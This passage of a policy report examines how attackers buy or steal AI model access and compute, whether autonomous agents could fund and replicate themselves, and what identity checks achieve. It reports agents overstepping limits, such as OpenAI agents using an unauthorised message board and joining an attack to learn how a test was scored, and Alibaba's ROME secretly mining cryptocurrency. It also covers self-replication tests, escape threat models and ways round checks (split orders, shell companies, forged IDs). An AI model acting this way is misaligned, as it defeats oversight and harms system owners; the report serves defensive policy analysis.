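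One of them, Poison Claude, said it charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token. At those rates, a $168 break-in would cost $8 to $25, though this only illustrates the saving because Poison Claude sold Anthropic's models. A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

Most of these customers are probably not hackers. People in China can't buy the leading American models directly, and Okta found that Chinese-language services seem to be more numerous and much larger than the English-language criminal ones. This demand keeps resellers in business whether or not attackers use them, and it makes an attacker's requests harder to distinguish from everyone else's.

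Resold access is also unreliable. The AI company may close the underlying account in the middle of a job, the reseller can read everything the customer sends, and some sellers are frauds. Anthropic found a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who advertised cheap Claude access, secretly served customers a different model, and installed software that stole customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group then sold to other resellers. A cheated hacker can't complain to a bank, but can buy from another seller the next day.

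When attackers buy from resellers, they make a payment that someone could stop. Poison Claude accepted two stablecoins pegged to the dollar, Tether and USD Coin, as well as bitcoin, ether and litecoin. An investigator could place an order to find the payment address, then ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the funds there. One freeze could hurt a business with hundreds of customers, so it would achieve more than pursuing a single attacker. But the freeze might come too late, or the reseller might ask for bitcoin instead.

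### Free trials and promotional credit

Resellers don't rely only on theft. Poison Claude said that it used accounts with free promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offers new cloud customers, which can be spent on AI models. Resold at 5 to 15 percent of the official price, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, so the business is profitable only if each account costs less than that to create or buy. Amazon offers another $100 to customers who complete certain tasks, which could raise the income to between $10 and $30 but takes more work. Anything that added $30 to the cost of a fake account, such as a stricter identity check at sign-up, would probably make this kind of resale unprofitable.

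Startup credits are worth much more than those $100 accounts. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000, and Anthropic up to $100,000. A reseller called Ecomagent said that startup credits paid for its discounts. Okta found a sign in Ecomagent's documentation that requests had gone through Google's cloud, but didn't see the same sign when it tested the service. The evidence that Ecomagent used startup credits is therefore mostly its own statement.

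Groups linked to China use similar methods, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. One, which Google calls UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available program that signs up for premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another, UNC5673, which has attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that its users can split the cost. If these groups work for the state, they can probably afford subscriptions, so they may use these methods mainly because losing a disposable account to a ban doesn't matter.

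The scale of fake sign-ups is hard to judge. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with one AI video company from 251 internet addresses. Okta says the attempts took place between June 2023 and July 2026, but an article on its own site, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), puts them all within one month of 2026. The monthly rate would be fewer than 3,000 attempts over the longer period, but more than 100,000 if they all took place in one month. Neither Okta nor Kirk says how many attempts succeeded.

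A free trial can still involve the payment system. Google, for example, requires new cloud customers to register a payment card before they receive free credit. Even if it charges nothing, a company can refuse a card that is already registered to fifty other accounts. It can't do this when a trial requires only an email address.

### How many of these purchases could someone have refused?

The table sorts the ten attackers by how they got model access. "Unknown" means the published accounts discussed here don't show how the attacker paid, or whether anyone did.

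| Attacker | Model access | Servers and network access | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days |
| Russian espionage group | Unknown | Disposable servers and registered domains, payment unknown | Anthropic disrupted it |
| Changsha group | Unknown | Commercial proxies, payment unknown | Anthropic banned the accounts |
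| JadePuffer | Unknown | A hacked server, plus a control server of unknown origin | None; a second campaign followed |
| Aur0ra | Unknown | Paid (rented servers) | None reported |
| UNC5673 | Unknown (pooled accounts) | Unknown | None reported |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen | Unknown | Anthropic disrupted it |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Unknown at first, then partly stolen | Amazon machines, payment unknown | Anthropic banned the accounts |
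| Former hotel-booking hacker | Unknown at first, then stolen | Proxies, payment unknown | Anthropic disrupted it |
| UNC6201 | Free (attempted) | Unknown | None reported |

None of the ten is known to have paid an AI company for a model with its own money, but some may have. Nothing is known about how six of them got access, and two more had their own access before they stole any. Only the hacktivist is known to have relied entirely on other people's keys, so anywhere from none to nine of the ten could have been paying customers at some point, which is too wide a range to base policy on.

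The way these cases were selected also skews the sample. Anthropic, the source for six of the ten, says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new rather than typical. A hacker who bought an ordinary subscription with his own card and lost it two days later wouldn't have been included. Thefts may be more noticeable because the victim receives a large bill and has a reason to complain.

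Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves wouldn't appear in an AI company's report. None of the accounts above describes an attacker renting GPUs to run a large model. Perhaps nobody does this yet, since hosted models are easier to use and attackers can often steal access instead of paying for it. It could also be happening where none of these investigators are looking.

Confirmed cases are scarce even for companies that investigate break-ins every day. Sophos reviewed its cases from the year to the end of June 2026 and found 86 that its staff had marked as involving AI. A closer look showed that only 34 of them involved hostile use of AI.

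The hacktivist got into 14 organisations in a month without paying for a model, so payment controls on model access can't stop every attacker. The Aur0ra gang rented its servers, so at least some attackers make purchases that a seller could refuse. These two cases don't show how common either method is.

In all six cases with a reported ending, Anthropic intervened, and none of the accounts mentions a declined card or a frozen wallet. These endings are hard to interpret because Anthropic was describing campaigns that it had disrupted, so its intervention was bound to appear in them. Anthropic also can't say whether the attackers moved to another company's model.

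AI companies already have much of the missing information. For every account they ban, they can check whether it had a payment card, which country the card was issued in, and whether the cardholder later reported it stolen. They could publish the totals without naming anyone. Figures for a few hundred banned accounts would be more useful for designing payment controls than another ten case studies.

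## Can an AI agent get money and spend it without a person's help?

Every attacker in those ten cases had people behind it who could open an account, rent a server or buy a stolen key. An agent without human help would have to earn or take money, hold it, spend it on compute, and keep running on what it bought. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give that name to a system that can do all of this without ongoing human involvement, and they think one could exist soon. There is no well-documented case yet, but researchers have tested most of the steps separately and found some much easier than others.

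### Tests of the separate steps

AISI published the best-known set of tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. Its 20 tasks cover what an agent would need to self-replicate, or set up working copies of itself on other machines. The agent has to obtain a model's parameters, get money and compute, install itself on a new machine and stay there. One task is to buy compute from a cloud company, and another is to pass a financial service's identity check.

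The models of early 2025 could start up machines at cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves, but they couldn't complete the whole sequence. Identity checks gave them particular trouble, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine. Such checks usually require an official document and often a live face, and a model has neither.

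According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks, but by the summer of 2025 two models were above 60 percent. The five best models did well at obtaining money and compute but badly at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there.

So the steps that involve buying things were already the easier ones, at least in a test. But the 60 percent is an average, so models could have failed every identity check. The tasks are also simplified, and UK AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

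*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence that AI can replicate on its own as "speculative" because the two studies it examined disagree. In one, models made live copies of themselves on the machine they were already using. The review counts the other, RepliBench, as evidence against self-replication. Neither study required an agent to find its own money and compute while avoiding detection. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely AI is to replicate on its own. Although the review is from 2026, the rating covers only models released up to mid-2025, more than a year before GPT-6.2 Astra.

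### Earning money

An agent can support itself if its expected income is at least equal to its running cost, which Qu and colleagues break down like this:

running cost = inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Evidence on AI agents' income is limited, and most of it suggests they earn little. One agent wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Running one agent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, costs $875 a month, or about $204 a week, so the blog's income would not quite have covered it. The same $200 would rent 50 H100s for about 80 minutes.

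Agents also did poorly at freelance work in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that used real projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. A leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Models have improved a lot since then, so that figure is probably out of date, especially for programming jobs.

Running a business takes judgement over weeks as well as skill at single tasks. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers. People had to fill the shelves. The shop lost money at first, partly because Claude sold some items below cost. Anthropic later wrote that an AI-run business seemed less far-fetched than before, but that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide.

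An AI agent that does good work still has to get hired and paid, a problem it shares with North Korea's remote IT workers. They are competent programmers who can't apply for Western jobs under their own names, so they depend on helpers. In July 2025 a US court sentenced one helper, a woman in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, she helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the company laptops at her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States, and received their wages in her own bank accounts. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

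If a state with thousands of skilled people still needed someone in Arizona to receive the wages, an agent looking for an ordinary job would probably need someone too. (Customers who pay in cryptocurrency are an exception, and an agent could look for those.)

An agent can also ask for money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large social media following, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. It was later given a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which it promoted until the holding was worth more than $1 million (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*). But Truth Terminal had a human creator looking after it, and much of its appeal was its novelty. An agent hiding from the police would struggle to raise money this way, because it depends on publicity.

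Claims that AI agents earn money by trading cryptocurrency deserve suspicion. Researchers at IC3, an academic group that studies cryptocurrency, surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence that most AI-agent platforms traded on their own. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* puts the combined value of their tokens at over $3 billion and their holders' losses at $191.7 million. Many of these "agents" may have made money mainly for the tokens' sellers.

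### Taking money

An AI agent could make more money by stealing it, for example from a smart contract. This is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out by fixed rules, without anyone approving each payment. The code is often public, and a mistake in it can let a stranger take the money. In November 2025, a thief stole more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

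Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They had ten AI models attack copies of the contracts in a simulator, and together the models exploited 207 of them. Some models may have reproduced older thefts from their training data, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves exploited after that data ended. Three models exploited just over half of these and took a simulated $4.6 million, 92 percent of it from two contracts.

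This doesn't show that an agent could live off such thefts, because every contract in the set had a known hole. A real thief has to search, and pays for the searches that find nothing. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two that were exploitable, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which leaves:

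profit = $3,694 − $3,476 = $218

That is $109 per flaw, and the total would pay for one break-in at the Zero Energy price. The agent would also have had to act quickly, because a real thief used the second flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the models found it. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the first. The simulator also gave each agent a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, whereas a real agent would start with only the money it already had.

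The test took place in October 2025, and models have become much better at this since. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a similar benchmark built from 117 flaws. According to the payments news site The Paypers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2 percent at draining funds from the benchmark's contracts, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 31.9 percent. The security auditor OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws rated severe can't be exploited in practice, so the scores aren't exact, but the improvement is large. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a later model, as another big jump in exploiting weaknesses in code.

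*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that finding a flaw was still the hard part in the original EVMbench results. GPT-5's costs fit this, since most of the $3,476 went on searching contracts where it found nothing. Better models should turn more of those searches into thefts. But smart contract developers can run the same models before they publish, so the easy targets may not last.

This is probably the way of getting money that best suits a hacking agent, because it requires no employer or customer and the proceeds arrive as cryptocurrency.

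### Holding money without a bank

A bank account is a contract, so the bank needs a customer whom a court can hold to its terms. An AI agent has no legal standing of its own, and even a company usually needs a human to register it and sign on its behalf.

A self-hosted wallet has no such requirement, because any program can generate the secret key for one. The rules also place few requirements on the holder. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, classified businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not its "users". An agent that receives cryptocurrency and spends it directly might never deal with a regulated exchange.

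However, agents have had trouble keeping money safe. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who gave it a malicious command. A bank might have stopped or reversed these payments, but a blockchain has no equivalent safeguard, so an agent acting alone could lose all its money through one mistake.

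More agents are becoming able to make such mistakes. UK AISI examined over 1,000 publicly listed connectors between AI systems and financial tools. Earlier connectors mostly let agents read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of new ones let agents carry out actions such as transfers and trades.

### Paying for a server

Software can already pay for a service without a person clicking "buy". Web servers return numbered codes, such as 404 for a missing page, and the web's designers reserved 402 for "Payment Required". Hardly anyone used it, partly because people dislike deciding whether a web page is worth a few cents. Software can make that decision instantly by following a spending rule that its owner sets once.

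A payment protocol called x402 puts the old code to work:

1. The agent asks a website for a service, such as a piece of data or some time on a model.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment from its wallet, almost always in stablecoins, and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment and delivers the service.

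The agent doesn't need a bank account or a card, and it gives a name only if the seller asks for one. The protocol's main use is to let ordinary software buy small things cheaply, and it wasn't designed for rogue agents. Card companies have built similar products, but these start with a customer who already has an account, so there is a person to trace.

The agent still has to find a seller. Some companies and marketplaces already sell model access and compute for cryptocurrency, so the agent might not need x402.

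### Keeping the server

An agent that pays for a server can still lose it. The company that owns the machine can switch it off at any time, which stops the agent no matter how much money it has. Qu and colleagues consider this the main weakness of an agent that funds itself but runs in only one place.

The way round it is to run many copies. The group of copies survives if it starts new ones faster than other people shut them down:

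rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each copy starts another every ten days on average, and hosting companies find and close each copy after an average of eight days. The daily rates are then 0.1 for new copies and 0.125 for shutdowns, so the group shrinks by about 2.5 percent a day and halves roughly every four weeks. If the companies took twelve days, the shutdown rate would fall to about 0.083 and the group would double about every six weeks.

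Payment controls can lower the rate of new copies, because a new copy normally needs a newly rented machine. In the twelve-day case, blocking one purchase in four would cut that rate from 0.1 to 0.075, and the group would start to shrink. So a control that misses most purchases could still help if hosting companies are also closing accounts and the agent can't easily try again with another seller.

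An agent's ability to get and spend money matters only if it buys the resources it uses. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models broke into other machines and installed working copies of themselves there without buying anything.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also involved no purchase, so no bank or card network would have detected it. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They don't seem to have wanted money, since their main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI was supplying their compute, so they never had to keep themselves running, but the incident shows that agents with these skills may take what they want instead of buying it.

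Instead of spending money on compute, an Alibaba agent called ROME used compute to mine cryptocurrency, which means helping to run a blockchain in return for new coins. While the company's researchers were training it, ROME opened hidden network connections and began mining without being told to. Alibaba owned the machines and paid the costs, so an agent in ROME's position can gain from mining even when the coins are worth less than the electricity. A seller of compute could have noticed unusual use of the machines, but there was no payment to block.

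### Does a wallet make an agent more dangerous?

Marino and Juels argue that an AI agent with cryptocurrency could cause kinds of harm that an agent with ordinary money couldn't. They attribute this to three features of cryptocurrency. The first is "autonomy", meaning that no bank can refuse or reverse a payment. The second is "anonymity", because a blockchain address doesn't reveal who owns it, or even whether the owner is human. The third is "automaticity", which comes from smart contracts. A smart contract pays out as soon as its conditions are met, so a supplier doesn't have to trust the buyer or know that the buyer is an AI.

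In one example, an owner tells an agent to increase the owner's cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if someone shuts the agent down, the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep taking money from victims.

For an agent that hacks, automaticity may be the most useful of the three. Criminals often cheat each other, so a seller of stolen passwords has little reason to trust an unknown buyer. A contract that guarantees payment partly solves this problem.

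Marino and Juels accept that blockchains do not fully resist outside control. Exchange points can identify customers, investigators can follow payments on a public ledger, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. They also argue that AI agents pose more than the old cryptocurrency problems of fraud and anonymous payments, because agents can operate at a much larger scale than people, can make strange errors, and may seek money as a step towards some other goal.

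Their case is stronger for bitcoin than for stablecoins, since no company can cancel a bitcoin payment, while the two biggest stablecoin issuers do freeze tokens. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, according to Allen and colleagues. An agent could insist on bitcoin, but fewer sellers would accept it, and the agent's balance might lose a tenth of its value in a bad week.

Allen and colleagues go further and warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape and copy itself. They point out that AI can complete increasingly long tasks alone, and that very different goals tend to lead to the same intermediate ones, such as getting resources and staying switched on.

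The best objection to the word "unstoppable" comes from the same survey, which Juels co-edited. A chapter on common misconceptions argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments without making the agent autonomous. The agent can pay without asking a person each time, but it doesn't become smarter or harder to switch off. Ordinary payment systems can provide the same automation.

The two positions are compatible if the agent runs on machines that no single company controls. Some projects already let developers run agents on decentralised networks, where the computers belong to many owners and it is unclear who could switch an agent off. These networks are better suited to small jobs, because their machines communicate over the public internet, which is slow compared with the wiring inside a data centre. An agent that needs 50 or more H100s to run its own model would struggle there, and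 if it rents access to a company's model instead, the company can ban it. For now, the agents hardest to shut down are probably those that run small models and have modest hacking skills, though those skills will grow as small models improve.

Financial regulators normally act against whoever runs a service. Allen and colleagues point out that if no human directs an agent's payments, it's unclear whom regulators could act against. Regulators could still put pressure on the companies the agent depends on, such as the issuer of its stablecoins and the owners of its servers.

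## What do identity checks at cloud and model providers stop?

Server owners can act before any regulator does, because they can turn a customer away at sign-up. But most of them check whether the customer can pay rather than who the customer is.

### Opening a cloud account

A new customer at a large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card or bank account. The company typically sends a code to the phone and puts a small temporary charge on the card. If both work, the account opens. The company rarely asks for a passport, so in effect it relies on the bank that issued the card to have seen one.

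Companies have to provide a little more, such as registration details and a tax number. The checks get stricter when a customer reserves chips for months ahead, because the seller wants a credit check and has to comply with export controls. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already look into the buyer to make sure it will pay.

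After sign-up, the main limit is a quota, the most that one account may rent at a time. New accounts often start with a quota of zero for the most powerful GPUs, so the customer has to ask for more and may have to explain why. Automated fraud systems can also suspend accounts whose use jumps suddenly. For an attacker who wants 50 H100s, the quota is probably a bigger obstacle than the card check. It doesn't stop someone who needs only one cheap server for a fake login page, and a thief who takes over an established account gets its quota too.

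A cloud company that knows who its customer is may still not know what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim note that the company can see the type of chip and the hours used, because it bills for them, but privacy terms usually bar it from inspecting the work. Some companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes inspection technically impossible. The bills for a hacking agent's model and a customer-service chatbot can be very similar.

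### Sellers that take cryptocurrency

Many small hosting companies ask for less proof of identity, and some accept cryptocurrency from customers who give only an email address. Decentralised GPU marketplaces such as Akash and Golem, where separate owners rent out their machines, let customers pay from self-hosted wallets. Hyperbolic, another such marketplace, accepts stablecoin payments from AI agents over the x402 payment protocol.

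These marketplaces are limited by their small size. Hyperbolic advertised "hundreds" of H100s in early 2026. If that meant 400, and half were free at any moment, a single 200-chip order would take all the free chips. An attacker who needed only a few chips could still rent them there easily.

This limits what stricter checks at the big clouds can achieve on their own. Such checks would push small attackers towards marketplaces that are already cheaper, and large attackers towards shell companies or theft. A legal duty on all sellers to check identities would help somewhat, because the bigger marketplaces, which have most of the chips, would probably comply rather than risk losing customers and investors.

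### The proposal to make sellers identify customers

The idea of legally requiring identity checks arose from concern about hacking and had little to do with AI. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American companies that rent out servers verify and record who opens an account. Foreign hackers had been renting US servers for attacks and abandoning them before investigators arrived.

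Egan and Heim adapted the idea to AI in 2023. They proposed that compute sellers identify any customer who uses about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then the leading model. The seller would collect the customer's registration papers, the names of its directors, and the identities of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it. The seller would check these details against government lists and report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. An unclear source of funding would count as a warning sign, and a customer who couldn't explain it might lose access.

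In a footnote, they also consider AI agents as customers, imagining a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself. They say sellers should make sure every buyer is a legitimate legal entity. This rule would be useful against an autonomous attacker, but under their scheme the full check would start only at the threshold.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule to carry out the 2021 order. It would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and record how each one paid, including any cryptocurrency wallet. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and in early 2026 the main check at the large cloud providers was still the payment card or bank account.

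Meanwhile, US officials turned their attention to China. US export rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

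The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of compute to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. The rule doesn't cover systems that recommend products or social media posts.

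The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, lists cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" among its reasons for the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. The Treasury also runs US financial sanctions, so it has worked on both compute checks and payment checks and is the department best placed to connect them.

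Congress has been considering bills on the same gap. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). It might encourage companies to report suspicions, but a company that has only checked a customer's card may have little to report. Another bill was pending in the Senate when the November rule came out (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026).

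Outside the United States, the best-known compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on companies that train very large models. These duties don't require cloud companies to find out who is renting their chips. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets identity standards for banks and publicly lists countries that fall short. Egan and Heim wanted something similar for compute, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a worldwide register of chips and identity checks on their buyers. For now, the November rule comes closest to an international identity requirement, because it applies to American chips in other countries.

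### Would an attacker reach the threshold?

The November rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H100 manages about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

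TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

H100s needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A HACCA might need 50 to 200 H100s, which is 7 to 26 percent of the 758 needed to reach the threshold. Renting 758 H100s at $2.95 an hour each would cost $1.6 million a month. An attacker could spend the whole $1 million budget of a group like Conti in three weeks and still be just short of the threshold. Even above the threshold, the rule would apply only if the supplier knew that the customer was a company from one of the listed countries or had a parent company there.

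Older thresholds are even further above the attacker's range. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule of January 2025 that the government never enforced and has now withdrawn, let exporters send any one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year. The rule classed this as a low amount that posed no significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than eight times the top of the attacker's range.

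Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two figures that often appear in proposals for regulating AI training. One is a cluster that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 101,000 H100s. The other is a running total of 10²⁵ operations. A seller can estimate that total from the bill:

H100-hours needed = 10²⁵ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 million

An attacker running 200 H100s at full speed would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and would pay $8.3 million in rent. With 50 chips, it would take more than six years. Egan and Heim's threshold was probably higher, since Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. They suggested warning the seller when a customer reaches 50 percent of the limit, but $1 million would buy only about 12 percent of 10²⁵ operations.

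| Threshold | Equivalent in H100s | Share that 200 H100s would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP (US rule, November 2026) | 758 chips | 26 percent |
| 26.9 million TPP a year (AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn) | 1,700 chips | 12 percent |
| 10²⁰ operations a second (proposed) | 101,000 chips | 0.2 percent |
| 10²⁵ operations in total (proposed) | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 percent a month |

The people who set these thresholds wanted to catch companies and states training powerful models. Egan and Heim explicitly left inference out of their scheme. They acknowledged that smaller models could already help with hacking, but thought other safeguards should deal with that risk.

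Lowering the threshold to 50 H100s, or about 790,000 TPP, would bring in many ordinary businesses, and the lower threshold would be easier to avoid than a training threshold. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so the customer can't easily spread the work across several sellers. Inference is easier to split, because a model with 1 trillion parameters fits on about 25 H100s and each copy can run in a different data centre. Someone who needs 200 chips could order 25 from each of eight sellers, and none of them would see anything unusual.

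Banks have dealt with the same trick for decades. US law makes them report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large deposits into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. The November rule partly addresses this kind of splitting by adding up the chips in "linked" data centres that operate as one system, but eight unrelated sellers wouldn't count as linked.

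To spot a split order, the sellers would have to compare customer lists, and competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It works only if the customer uses the same identity at both companies, so sellers need reliable identity checks first.

A basic check on every account, like the one in the 2021 order, therefore fits this threat better than any of the compute thresholds. Egan and Heim suggested combining the two, with a light check for everyone and a thorough one for the largest customers. The light check would also cover the ordinary servers that attackers use for phishing and controlling hacked machines. Unlike a 50-chip threshold, it wouldn't go out of date as models get smaller.

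### Checks at model companies

AI companies that sell access by the token also at first asked customers for little more than an email address and a payment card. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for customers who wanted access to some of its most advanced models. Someone from the organisation had to submit a government-issued identity document, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

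The 90-day limit may matter more than the document requirement. An attacker who loses one account a week to bans would need documents from about 13 different people every 90 days to replace them, compared with only 13 working cards under a card check. If someone lends a document, the police also have a name to follow up.

In 2026 the leading companies went further and linked access to their models' hacking abilities to the user's identity. In February, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security workers fewer refusals if they verify their identity. OpenAI's models normally refuse or restrict some security requests, because the person asking to find a flaw may be the software's owner or an attacker. In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general sale and gave it to selected companies and software maintainers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix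 flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

These programmes suit the problem better than a compute threshold because they restrict the dangerous ability directly and let the company keep monitoring how customers use it. The $168 price of the Zero Energy break-in doesn't include getting past cyber safeguards, because AISI ran that test with them off. An ordinary customer would have to get past them, while someone with vetted access might face fewer, so a vetted account is worth far more to a thief.

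The protection is temporary, though, because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the newest models on hacking tasks, and anyone can download them without showing identification. Vetting gives defenders those months to find and patch flaws. After that, vetting matters only for capabilities that the open models still lack.

Resale also weakens the checks. The Aur0ra gang used Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic could verify Cursor perfectly and still learn nothing about the gang. Egan and Heim's scheme would partly address this for compute by having sellers investigate, where relevant, anyone who rents the chips from their customer. A model company could require resellers by contract to investigate their own customers, but it would then depend on how well they did so.

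### How often checks fail

A company account is only as trustworthy as the company behind it. A shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business, has genuine registration papers and can get a genuine tax number. If the firm that set up the shell company never asked who owned it, the cloud company probably can't find out either.

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy it is to get an anonymous shell company. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries, and asked for a company that would keep their identity private. International standards require these firms to identify the real owner. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification and 22 percent didn't ask for any documents.

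The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what affected firms' responses. Mentioning the international rules didn't make firms more likely to follow them. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were less likely to answer emails that hinted at corruption or terrorism, but many firms that did answer still didn't ask for identification. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

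For an attacker who can ask repeatedly, the failure rate is worse than it looks. If each reply has an independent 22 percent chance of coming from a firm that wants no documents, the chance of finding at least one in five replies is:

1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71 percent

An AI agent could send all the emails in a few minutes. The experiment is more than a decade old, and some countries have tightened their rules since. Egan and Heim expected a new US law to help, because from January 2024 most US companies would have to tell the Treasury who controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

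AI can now produce convincing pictures of identity documents, which weakens checks on individuals. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that it had passed the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with an image of a fake British passport, from a website that charged $15 per document. Entrust, which sells identity checks, counted 244 percent more digitally altered or invented documents in 2024 than in 2023. That figure includes forgeries made with ordinary editing software and covers only those Entrust caught. The share that got through matters more, but a company that sells the checks has little reason to publish it.

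Many services now also ask for a live video of the customer's face, which is harder to fake than a photograph, though it can now be faked. The quality of any one check may matter less than the number of attempts a customer gets. Suppose a check catches 95 percent of forgeries. Someone who can try 20 times, with a new forgery each time, has a 64 percent chance of getting in. If the seller links the attempts, for example by device or card, and allows only two, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

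Researchers could repeat the *Global Shell Games* experiment on compute sellers fairly cheaply. With legal permission, they would try to open accounts under invented names at a few hundred cloud companies and marketplaces, and record what each one asked for. The results would show where a new rule would make the most difference.

### Cost, privacy and foreign competition

Identity checks are expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial firms spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They argue that checks on compute customers would cost much less, because they would cover only a handful of very large customers at a few rich companies, and those customers already have the necessary documents because their banks require them.

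That reply works only for a high threshold. A rule that could catch an attacker renting 50 chips, or a single server, would apply to a huge number of students, hobbyists and small firms. Still, a basic check at sign-up should cost much less than the bank figure, since banks also monitor transactions and investigate suspicious ones. The payments company Stripe has charged $1.50 for an automated check of a document and a selfie. At that price, checking a million customers would cost $1.5 million, which a large cloud company could easily afford. A small host whose customers pay $5 a month would find the cost harder to absorb, and might lose customers who don't want to bother with the check.

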